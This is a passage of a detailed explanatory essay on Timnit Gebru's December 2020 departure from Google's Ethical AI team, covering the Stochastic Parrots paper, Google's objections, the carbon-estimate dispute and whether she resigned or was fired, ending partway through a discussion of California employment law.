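# Timnit Gebru's exit from Google's Ethical AI team in December 2020

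## Google's Ethical AI team before the dispute, 2018 to 2020

On 2 December 2020 Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led its Ethical AI team. She had disagreed with management for about two weeks over a research paper on the risks of large language models, programs that learn to predict words by training on very large amounts of text. Google says that Gebru resigned, and Gebru says that Google fired her. She had written that she would leave at a later date unless the company met certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says she never offered it.

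### The people and the reporting line

The Ethical AI team was a group of about a dozen people in Google Research who studied the social harms of AI. Most of the published detail about what happened inside the team comes from two long 2021 articles, WIRED's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) and Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Both rely heavily on Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their colleagues as sources. Google answered Bloomberg through spokesmen, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, declined an interview.

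Mitchell, an expert in software that generates language from images, came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the team in 2017. Gebru joined her as co-lead in September 2018. Both reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of the AI lab Google Brain, whom they came to see as an ally. Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain who by 2021 oversaw more than 3,000 people, ranked above them. Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering in Google Research, became involved in the dispute in November 2020, when she gave the order to retract the paper. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and Bengio resigned that April.

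Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, fled the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea at 15 and reached the United States as a refugee. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford and worked on audio circuitry at Apple, then wrote a doctoral thesis in computer vision. For one project, she and her collaborators used software to identify 22 million cars in Google Street View photographs of 200 American cities, and showed that the cars could be used to predict traits such as a neighbourhood's racial make-up. By the end of the thesis, she thought most work of this sort, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias. In 2017 she moved to a Microsoft group that studied fairness. She had also started an email list for Black researchers, which grew into the organisation Black in AI.

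Dean and Bengio met Gebru at a Black in AI event in December 2017 and suggested she come to Google. She hesitated because several women had warned her about harassment and bullying there. According to Simonite, Gebru was close to turning the job down until Mitchell offered to lead the team with her.

### Gender Shades, datasheets and model cards

Gebru owed her reputation outside the field mainly to an audit of commercial software. In *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), she and Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, tested three products that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. The two existing photo collections they examined were a poor test because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa,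 Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the upper three types as darker.

They then ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Google offered no public gender classifier at the time, so they did not test one. The products got the following percentages of faces wrong:

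| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company that quoted only the last column could make its product look fit for everyone. To test the objection that the African portraits were on average of lower quality than the European ones, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were sharp and consistent and the range of skin types was widest. The pattern held, with Microsoft's classifier getting 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong and making no mistakes on the other South Africans. They did not attribute the whole gap to skin colour, since darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were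 rare in the training photographs.

"Gender Shades" (2018), which Gebru co-wrote with Joy Buolamwini, tested gender classification and grouped people by skin type because racial categories vary between countries. Press accounts often refer instead to Black women and to face recognition, which is a different task. Gebru's later work gives the study's worst error rate as 33 per cent, but the 2018 paper reported 34.7 per cent.

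Gebru worked at Microsoft when the study came out, and she had given her managers little notice that it covered a Microsoft product. A product manager questioned her about it, but she faced no further consequences. Her laboratory posted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage.

Her next project took its idea from her years at Apple, where engineers consulted a standard data sheet before putting any component into a device. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every collection of training data come with a similar document. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, and what others should and should not use it for. A version from January 2020 also has questions about offensive content and the energy the work consumed. Gebru and her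 colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped writing them would make the creators stop and think.

Model cards apply the same idea to the finished system. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) described a one- or two-page record of what a model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs on different groups of people and combinations of groups, such as older women. Gebru was one of the paper's nine authors. Google's cloud computing division used the cards to tell the public how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images.

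### What the team did inside Google

The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted it to change products. Simonite gives the example of Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails and tended to refer to an engineer as "he". A member of the team raised this privately with an engineer on the product, and after further conversations Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns.

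Simonite gives no date for this, and it resembles a story about Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes a user's sentences. Google blocked the feature from suggesting "him" or "her", according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. A spokesperson told Mashable that the company had noticed the problem in January 2018 and dealt with it before the launch in May, some months before Gebru arrived. If both stories are about the same fix, Google made it while Mitchell led the team alone.

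Google's limits on face recognition cost it more, because it gave up potential revenue to competitors. Microsoft and Amazon sold services that customers, including police forces, could use for almost anything. Google launched a service that recognised only public figures, and sold it only to media companies it had vetted. Simonite credits the Ethical AI team with helping to persuade Google to adopt these limits.

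Other proposals met resistance. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether pedestrian detection at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, worked equally well for people of different skin tones. Bloomberg reports that her group could go ahead only after months of meetings and legal haggling. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be reliable. Gebru also told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that public relations and policy staff had previously "watered down" research results. This is only her account, but it helps explain why she at first expected to be asked to reword the language-model paper rather than ordered to withdraw it.

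She told Bloomberg that when she could not get a hearing inside Google, the team would sometimes publish a paper and wait for outside attention to change things within the company. A manager could reasonably have seen this as pressure on Google, though it was also close to what Google had hired a team of well-known researchers to do.

### Complaints, lawyers and a quarrel on a mailing list

Two months after she started, Gebru joined thousands of Google employees in the walkout of November 2018. The protest followed a New York Times report that the company had paid $90 million to a departing executive despite an accusation of sexual misconduct against him. Gebru wrote about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior posts in a discussion of the protest on Brain Women and Allies, the internal mailing list to which she would send her critical email two years later. Dean and a human resources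 representative called her in to talk about her comments on the protest.

Gebru and Mitchell then took a longer list of grievances to Dean over lunch. They said that women at Google Research held lower positions than less qualified men, and Mitchell said that vague complaints about her personality had blocked her promotion. Bloomberg's sources describe Dean as cautious and sceptical. He disputed that the company systematically placed women too low, but he promised to look into the claims. As a result, Google promoted Gebru, saying that the hiring committee had not seen her full résumé, an explanation she doubted, and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors. The friction continued, and in 2019 the two women and two colleagues circulated a document complaining that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags".

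The most serious of these episodes began in autumn 2018, when Gebru and another researcher warned their superiors that people at another institution had accused a male colleague of sexual harassment. About a month later, according to Bloomberg, Dean put the man in charge of a significant new research project. Dean fired him in July 2019. Simonite writes that he did so after several people at Google had made accusations against the man, while Bloomberg's sources say the official reason was "leadership issues". The man's lawyers then sent Google a letter accusing the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised the women to hire their own. The women did, and their lawyers told Google that it had a duty to represent its employees. The women heard no more about it. Google says that it began investigating as soon as it received the reports, that the man left before the investigation was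 complete, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg are inaccurate.

Google gave Gebru a diversity award in autumn 2019, and Dean supported her promotion in spring 2020. But she told MIT Technology Review that when she was due to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew she could get fired. She said she had asked other new managers at her level, and none had faced anything similar.

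Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One Google researcher, who spoke to Simonite anonymously, called her behaviour "very far outside the norm" and pointed to a quarrel in summer 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. On a mailing list for new AI papers, a male colleague posted enthusiastically about a text generator that had just opened to commercial customers. Gebru replied with a warning from a prominent woman in the field that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. Others continued the conversation without mentioning her comment. She criticised them for ignoring her and called this a common and toxic pattern. She says that one man then wrote to her privately that he was not surprised people harassed her online, and a heated argument about racism and sexism at work followed.

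The anonymous researcher thinks episodes like this made some people avoid Gebru or certain technical subjects, for fear of an argument about race and gender. Gebru does not deny that the exchange grew heated, but says it was productive because it forced people to attend to what she and other women had experienced at Google. She also accepts that speaking out made her enemies, and says she felt she had to speak out as a Black woman. The two accounts largely agree on what happened, but differ on whether her tone or the silence that provoked it was at fault.

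### Large language models and Google Search

The team was about to begin studying language models, the technology behind that quarrel. To train a language model, engineers hide some of the words in ordinary text and have the model guess them. After each round of guesses, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the right words become more likely. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so engineers can use as much as they can collect and afford to process.

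Google's model was BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 per cent of the words or word fragments in each passage and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters. The training text was 3.3 billion words from a collection of books and the English Wikipedia. With a little further training, BERT could do tasks such as answering questions about a passage or judging whether two sentences contradict each other.

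GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in mid-2020, predicts the next word from the words before it, which lets it write at length. It had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a stock of nearly 500 billion. About 60 per cent of the training mix came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and only 3 per cent from Wikipedia. They filtered the archive for quality, but what remained was too large for anyone to read through. They also tried to remove passages that appeared in the tests they planned to give the model. A bug left some of these in, and by the time they found it, retraining would have cost too much. Gebru had argued that engineers should document what is in their data, which was hard to do with a dataset of this size.

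BERT was the model that mattered to Google's business. In October 2019 the company announced in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States, and called this the biggest advance in search in five years. One example was a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. The older system had missed the importance of the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. A year later Google said it was using BERT in almost every English query.

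Simonite recounts that a reporter at the press event for the 2019 launch asked whether BERT might pick up sexist patterns of language. Dean said Google looked for this in all its machine-learning products, and he cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Another reporter asked whether the advertising team used BERT too, and a search executive said they surely must. Within a year, a language model had become part of Google's main product, and the company was citing the Ethical AI team's work as a reason to trust it.

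In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, although two other teams that worked on responsible AI took part and a product manager led a discussion of ethics.

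## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and Google's objections to it

In the same month, Gebru sent a Twitter message to Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, asking whether she had written anything about the ethical questions that large language models raise. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together. They aimed for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), whose 7 October deadline left them little more than a month at best. Bender (2022) says in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* that only the pooled knowledge of seven co-authors made it possible to write the paper in that time.

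"Stochastic Parrots" based its argument on a survey of existing research and included no new experiments or data analysis. Simonite reports that Mitchell considered the project worthwhile but expected readers to find it boring. An academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". In October, Dean praised Gebru in an annual review and encouraged her to help make Google's language software consistent with the company's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that it was not his area but that he would learn from reading it.

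### Who wrote it

The published version names four authors: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", who gives her affiliation as "The Aether". But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reported six co-authors, four of them at Google, and withheld most of the names at Bender's request.

"Stochastic Parrots" had seven authors, according to its acknowledgements, which add that an employer required some of them to remove their names. Bender later listed all seven as herself, Gebru, McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. This agrees with Dean's message to his staff, which said Gebru had "four fellow Googlers" and some outside collaborators as co-authors. The magazine's count of six makes sense if it left out Gebru. When the final text was due on 22 January 2021, Google still did not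 let its employees put their names to it. Mitchell, who still worked there, therefore appeared under an altered name, while Gebru, who had left, listed Black in AI as her affiliation.

### What the paper argues

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asks whether researchers have thought enough about the risks of making language models ever larger. Its table of recent models runs from BERT to Google's Switch-C, which has 1.57 trillion parameters.

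"Stochastic Parrots" first addresses the financial cost and environmental harm of large language models. It cites an estimate that a tiny improvement in machine translation, 0.1 points on a standard score, costs about $150,000 in computing, which shuts out researchers without rich backers. The environmental harm falls on people who get little in return. The paper asks whether it is fair that residents of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people whom floods had recently affected in Sudan, should bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

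"Stochastic Parrots" then argues that even a huge collection of web pages does not represent everyone, because people are left out at several steps. OpenAI collected the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links posted on Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. It then filtered GPT-3's web text for pages that resembled GPT-2's training text. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. The developers of another large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them to do with sex, and so probably lost many pages that LGBTQ people had written for each other. A finished model also keeps the language of its training date, while social movements continue to change how people talk.

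Bender and colleagues argue that testing the model afterwards does not solve this. Automatic detectors of toxic language can rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalised group, and testers find bias only against the groups they think to check. The paper therefore recommends setting a budget for documentation first and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. This extends Gebru's earlier idea of datasheets by making documentation a limit on the size of the dataset.

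"Stochastic Parrots" argues, third, that researchers working on large language models could have been doing other work instead. About 26 per cent of a sample of papers published at three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Many researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of language understanding, which the models passed partly by picking up accidental cues in the questions. Bender had also argued in earlier work that a language pairs forms with meanings. Since the training text contains only the forms, she thought a model could not learn the meanings from it, however high it scored.

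The title comes from the last argument. When people read, they form a picture of who is speaking and what that person intends, even when there is no speaker. Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They call this a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and argue that any coherence in its text comes from the reader.

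"Stochastic Parrots" gives several examples of the harm language models could do. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts so that newcomers feel they are among friends. A user could extract personal information that a model had memorised, and larger models are more vulnerable to this. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The arrest predates BERT, so it is evidence about fluent mistakes in general and not about large models.

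The recommendations are mild compared with the title. Researchers should:

- weigh the environmental and financial cost before they start, and report it
- choose and document their data instead of taking whatever is easy to collect
- hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why
- consult the people whom a system might affect
- put more effort into methods that do not need ever larger models

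Bender and colleagues accept that large models have benefits, such as better automatic captions for deaf people, and wonder whether developers could watermark machine-written text. They want the field to back away from ever larger models but do not call for a ban.

### Google's objections

Dean set out his objections to the paper's content in an email to staff on 3 December 2020, which appears in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work to reduce it.

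The first charge is too strong. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft, which mentioned several efforts to shrink language models and reduce the computation they need, but argued that these were not enough. In the published version, Bender and colleagues discuss DistilBERT, which has about a fifth of BERT's parameters, and several other ways of compressing a model. They also cite campaigns to judge research by its efficiency. Some of this may not have been in the draft, because they revised it before publication and the reference list grew from 128 entries to 158.

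Dean's objection about bias was stronger. The magazine says the draft covered research on *measuring* bias, but Dean's complaint was that it left out research on *reducing* it. Even the published version has little on reducing bias. Bender and colleagues discuss filtering and suggest that further training on carefully chosen text might help, but they do not survey the available methods. A few more paragraphs would have fixed this.

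Google's unsigned feedback, which Gebru's manager read aloud to her, is harder to check because it is known only from her memory and notes. According to Simonite, it included complaints that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had "engineered" its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems. The complaint about tone is a matter of taste, though the paper does give far less space to benefits than to risks. The engineering claim could have been a serious answer, and Google had kept gendered pronouns out of Gmail's suggestions. But Dean's email does not repeat the claim or offer evidence for it, and a fix in one product would not refute a paper about language models in general.

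Bender replied that she was "very open" to adding references, and that the existing list of 128 had already taken more knowledge than one or two authors could have. FAccT's reviewers had finished their main reviews before the story reached the press, so they did not know whose work they were judging. The paper was among the acceptances the conference announced on 22 December 2020. Independent experts evidently did not think any gaps in its references disqualified it, although this does not prove that nothing was missing.

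### The energy figures

Dean came back to the environmental section so often that, according to Simonite, some researchers joked he would have "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone. The dispute goes back to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), in which Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the emissions from several kinds of language research. They put one training run of BERT at 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms) of carbon dioxide equivalent, close to one passenger's share of a return flight between New York and San Francisco. Their most famous figure was 284 tonnes, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes.

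That figure was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best. Google had run this one to find a design called the Evolved Transformer. A developer does such a search once and can then train the resulting model many times.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, corrected the estimate in April 2021, reducing it 88-fold. Most of its authors, including Dean, worked at Google. Google Research's *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* attributes the error to two assumptions by Strubell and colleagues. They had assumed ordinary graphics chips in an average American data centre, but Google used its own more efficient chips and data centres, which accounts for a factor of about 5. They had also assumed that the search trained the full-sized model each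 time, when it actually used small stand-ins, which accounts for a further factor of 18.7.

| Activity | Estimate from | Kilograms of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the Evolved Transformer | Strubell and colleagues | 284,019 |
| The same search, corrected | Google Research | 3,223 |
| One training run of BERT | Strubell and colleagues | about 650 |
| One training run of the Evolved Transformer | Patterson and colleagues | 2.4 |

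The last figure allows for clean electricity that Google bought; without that it would be 14.3 kilograms.

Google also complained that later papers confused emissions from the search with emissions from training a model. Bender and colleagues come close to this mistake, because they mention the search but attribute the 284 tonnes to a "training procedure". Bender's slides used the same phrase in September 2022. MIT Technology Review went further and told readers to treat the figure as the minimum for training a model once.

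Dean was right that the best-known number in the section was much too high. But the 88-fold correction came out four months after Gebru's exit and a month after the paper, so nobody could have cited it in the autumn of 2020.

Strubell later replied on Twitter that Google's estimates were "technically more correct", mainly because they drew on proprietary information, and that the original ones were reasonable given what was public in 2019. Strubell's example, the carbon intensity of Google's data centres, concerns only the smaller of the two errors, but Patterson and colleagues also wrote that outsiders rarely have the information needed for such estimates. Strubell objected that senior researchers kept citing the old figure, and said that dealings with Dean and Patterson had contributed to a decision to leave a part-time job at Google. Patterson (2023) was still showing a slide about "dire"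 estimates that had turned out to be faulty.

The two sides largely agree on what researchers should do. Patterson and colleagues endorsed Strubell's call to publish training times and hardware, and they wanted reviewers to consider efficiency when judging a paper. Their own figures also show that training could cause substantial emissions, though the number of parameters is a poor guide to the amount. Training Google's chatbot Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters, caused 96 tonnes of emissions, about as much as 19 average people cause in a year. Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.5 trillion parameters, caused 59 tonnes, and a translation model with 600 billion caused 4.3, because these two models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word.

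### Outside critics

In January 2021, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*. He agreed with most of the paper and urged people to read it, but he thought it was wrong to focus on model size. He argued that small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and produce racist text, so readers might wrongly conclude that small models are safe. Gebru answered on social media that the paper counted the amount of training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg replied that the paper had shown only that a large dataset doesn't guarantee quality, not that it does harm.

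I would put it between the two.

Most of the paper's concerns also apply to small models, but Goldberg overstated this by writing that none of them is about size. Larger models leak more of their training data, and a dataset can be too large for anyone to document.

Goldberg's other complaint was that "Stochastic Parrots" takes a political position without admitting it. In his reading, the paper calls for models to reflect one view of how the world should be, when a model that reflects its data faithfully is often more useful. A historian may want the prejudices of a period left in, and an abuse filter has to recognize abusive words. He preferred to deal with harmful output in each application. Several readers replied on his page that the paper describes what can go wrong when someone deploys a model and does not prescribe how every model should behave. Goldberg added a note that anyone who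 read the paper that way could easily agree with both sides. He also conceded that current models do not reflect even their own data accurately, because they exaggerate what is common in it.

### The claims in 2025 and 2026

Concern about energy has shifted from training models towards running them. Bender and colleagues had expected this, and Patterson and colleagues cited estimates that running models already accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the computing. In August 2025 Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a one-kilowatt heater for just under a second. That figure excludes training, and the total depends on how many prompts people send. Google researchers had predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that the problem would ease, but Strubell called the claim unsupported.

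Later research has weakened the paper's claim about meaning more than its other claims. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not based on any model of the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans text before writing it.

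AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had long been open. A system that only recombined phrases it had seen would be very unlikely to produce a long new argument in which every step is valid. The worry that larger models would misdirect research has also held up poorly.

One defence of the paper is that its definition covers systems trained only to predict text, while developers now also train their models, for instance, to follow instructions and prefer accurate answers. The definition would then stand, but it would no longer describe the systems people use. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the claim about meaning either irrelevant or completely wrong, but grants that the paper raises many valid ethical concerns.

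Bender has not given up the parrot comparison. In a later lecture on medicine, she said that language models only mimic the use of language and have almost no appropriate uses. Part of her position does not depend on what the models can do. In the paper, she and her colleagues argued that meaning depends on a speaker who intends something and can answer for its truth, and a correct proof does not show that the system that produced it is such a speaker. Their practical warnings do not depend on the comparison either, since readers still trust fluent text too easily and a model can still pick up prejudices from undocumented data.

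## The retraction order and the end of Gebru's employment

Gebru first heard of Google's objections six weeks after the paper had gone to FAccT. She had submitted it on 7 October 2020 for internal review, Google's check of employees' papers before outside release. Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The conference deadline was also 7 October, so one of these dates may be off by a day, but both sides agree that the review took about a day and that someone at Google approved the paper. Gebru said her manager, Samy Bengio, had approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020).

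### From 19 November to 3 December

On the afternoon of Thursday 19 November, Gebru received a calendar invitation to a meeting starting about two and a half hours later. Nobody would tell her what it was about. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, the vice president above Bengio, ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, or to remove the Google authors' names. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable.

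Google does not dispute that it gave the order. Dean told staff that he and Kacholia "ultimately made" the decision. But Simonite, writing six months later, could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped or why.

Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He did so on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November. Gebru spent much of the holiday writing a six-page reply, which she titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know whose feedback it was. She sent it to Kacholia on the 27th and asked for more conversation "rather than just further orders". On Monday the 30th, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had either withdrawn the paper or removed the names. By then Gebru had reached New Mexico on a previously planned road trip. Most of the detail about these days comes from Gebru, who gave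 much of it in an interview with MIT Technology Review. Google declined to comment on the interview.

On 1 December Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style protection for AI ethics researchers. The same day she sent two emails.

According to Simonite's summary of her email to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. If Google refused, the summary says, she would leave once she had had time to make sure that her team would not be too destabilised. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that the email was unpublished. Much of the later argument depends on its exact wording, for which the evidence is what Gebru and Google have said about it.

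Her other email, which did not mention resigning, went to the Brain Women and Allies list, and Platformer published it in full. Colleagues had been writing a document about how few women the research organisation had hired that year, roughly 14 per cent of its hires. Gebru told them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that 39 per cent of Bengio's hires were women, but that he had no incentive to do this and leaders faced no consequences for doing worse. She described the retraction order as an example of how Google silenced marginalised people. She advised her readers to focus on holding leaders accountable and to think about what pressure could come from outside, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus.

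The following night, in Austin, Gebru got a message from a member of her team: "You resigned??" She then found Kacholia's reply in her personal inbox. Google had cut off her work account. According to Vice, Bengio didn't know of any resignation. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. On 3 December, Dean emailed the research staff to say that the company accepted her decision to resign.

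### The case for each side

Dean's email contains most of Google's case. He wrote that the company required two weeks for such reviews, that the authors had given a day's notice, and that they had submitted the paper without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors, which counts against the idea that it was simply hostile to their research. When the decision went against Gebru, she set conditions for staying. According to Dean, one was that Google reveal everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. A company could reasonably refuse this, since people who comment on a colleague's work in confidence may not do so again if they are named. Gebru was also a manager, and on the same day she had told hundreds of colleagues that their diversity work was pointless and suggested outside pressure on their employer.

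Dean overstated this last point a little when he wrote that she had told people to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She had told them to stop writing documents and work on accountability instead. But she had also dismissed the organisation's diversity targets and its calls for more mentoring, so his reading had some basis.

Gebru says she told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it, and that for two months they only asked for updates. She told Dean about the draft in October. She also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, who thought it sounded interesting and asked for a copy. More than 30 researchers received the draft for comment. Gebru deliberately included people who built large language models and people likely to disagree with her.

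None of this was a two-week review, because Dean had only heard about the paper and Croak never received it. But it shows that Gebru was not trying to hide the paper from anyone.

Her complaint about what followed is stronger. Google approved the paper, then reversed itself on advice from people it would not name, given in a document she was not allowed to see. When she asked what to add or remove, Kacholia repeated the order. There was time for changes, because Google had set the 27 November deadline itself and FAccT did not need the final text until 22 January 2021. Gebru was willing to give up her authorship in return for an explanation and a better procedure. She then lost her job, in part for complaining to colleagues about how Google had treated her.

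### How Google usually reviewed papers

Members of Gebru's team replied in a public letter on 7 December that Google applied its review policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". By their figures, most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 per cent after it. The Verge (2020) saw the internal analysis behind these figures. Allowing only one day for review would be a serious breach if Google had always insisted on two weeks.

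The figures do not fully rebut Dean, because they show when Google approved papers, and a reviewer can be slow with a paper that arrived two weeks early. But if Google approved a paper after the conference deadline, the researchers had normally already submitted it. Submitting a paper before the review was complete was therefore common, and Google is unlikely to have treated it as grounds for withdrawal each time.

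Accounts also differ on what reviewers were supposed to check. Dean wrote that Google aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in its rigour. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive disclosures but "never for the quality of the literature review", MIT Technology Review reported. William Fitzgerald, a former Google public relations manager, also cast doubt on Dean's account.

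Later that month, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year, which neither side had mentioned. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. Three current employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy began in June. Eight current and former employees said it was in addition to the standard review, which looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

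In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a study of content recommendation shortly before publication told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

This partly supports Dean, because Google's review did go beyond trade secrets by the autumn of 2020. It also makes his description of the review less convincing, because the extra checks were meant to catch ethical, legal and reputational problems, not missing citations. His "cross functional team" sounds to me more like a sensitive-topics panel than a group of academic referees, though there is no direct evidence that the paper went through that process. If it did, Gebru had followed at least part of the procedure by telling public relations and policy staff in advance.

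I think the two-week rule probably existed and the authors probably broke it. But Google enforced the rule too loosely for the breach to explain the retraction order, and the normal response to a late paper would be a late review, not withdrawal without a chance to revise.

### Resigned or fired

VentureBeat reported that Gebru has said she did not offer her resignation. She also told Bloomberg that she would plan to resign after a transition period if there was no more discussion of the paper. Dean similarly said that she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google did not meet her demands. Both sides agree that she raised the possibility of leaving at a future date, depending on Google's answer.

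Kacholia's reply is public because Gebru posted it on Twitter. Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces the text.

| | Gebru's offer, as both sides describe it | Kacholia's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Would she leave? | Yes, if Google refused her conditions | Google refuses them and accepts her resignation |
| When? | On a later date, still to be settled | The same day |
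| Why then? | To give her team time to adjust | Because of her email to the mailing list |

Kacholia acknowledged that Gebru had a later date in mind, but wrote that the end of the employment "should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". A company cites bad conduct when it is dismissing someone and does not need to do so to accept a resignation. Kacholia's reply therefore weakens Google's best argument, which is that its refusal met the condition Gebru had set, so that she had in effect resigned.

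California has official guidance on this kind of case because the state must decide whether people who claim unemployment benefits quit their jobs or lost them. Under California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, an employer who ends a job before the employee's announced leaving date has discharged her if she loses wages as a result. In one precedent, a woman gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November, but her employer let her work only until 31 October. The state's appeals board held that the employer had discharged her. In another, the employer sent a woman away on 26 December but paid her until 31 December, her chosen leaving date, and the board held that she had quit.

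Kacholia promised Gebru a final paycheck but offered no pay for a transition period. Unless Google later paid her for one, this suggests a discharge. The case is not clear-cut, because Gebru had apparently not named a departure date, and without one it is hard to say what wages she lost. Vice overstated the law when it wrote that a worker in her position counts as fired in California, since the rule it described requires a date and pay also matters under the official guidance.

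Google could also appeal to a rule under which a discharged employee counts as having quit if she knowingly left the employer no reasonable alternative. A California appeal court considered this rule in the case of Stephanie Kelley, a marketing director at a cosmetics company. When she was about to return from stress leave, her lawyer first asked for several things, including a written job description and a promise that the company would not retaliate against her for reporting sexual harassment. The company called these unacceptable conditions and ended her employment.

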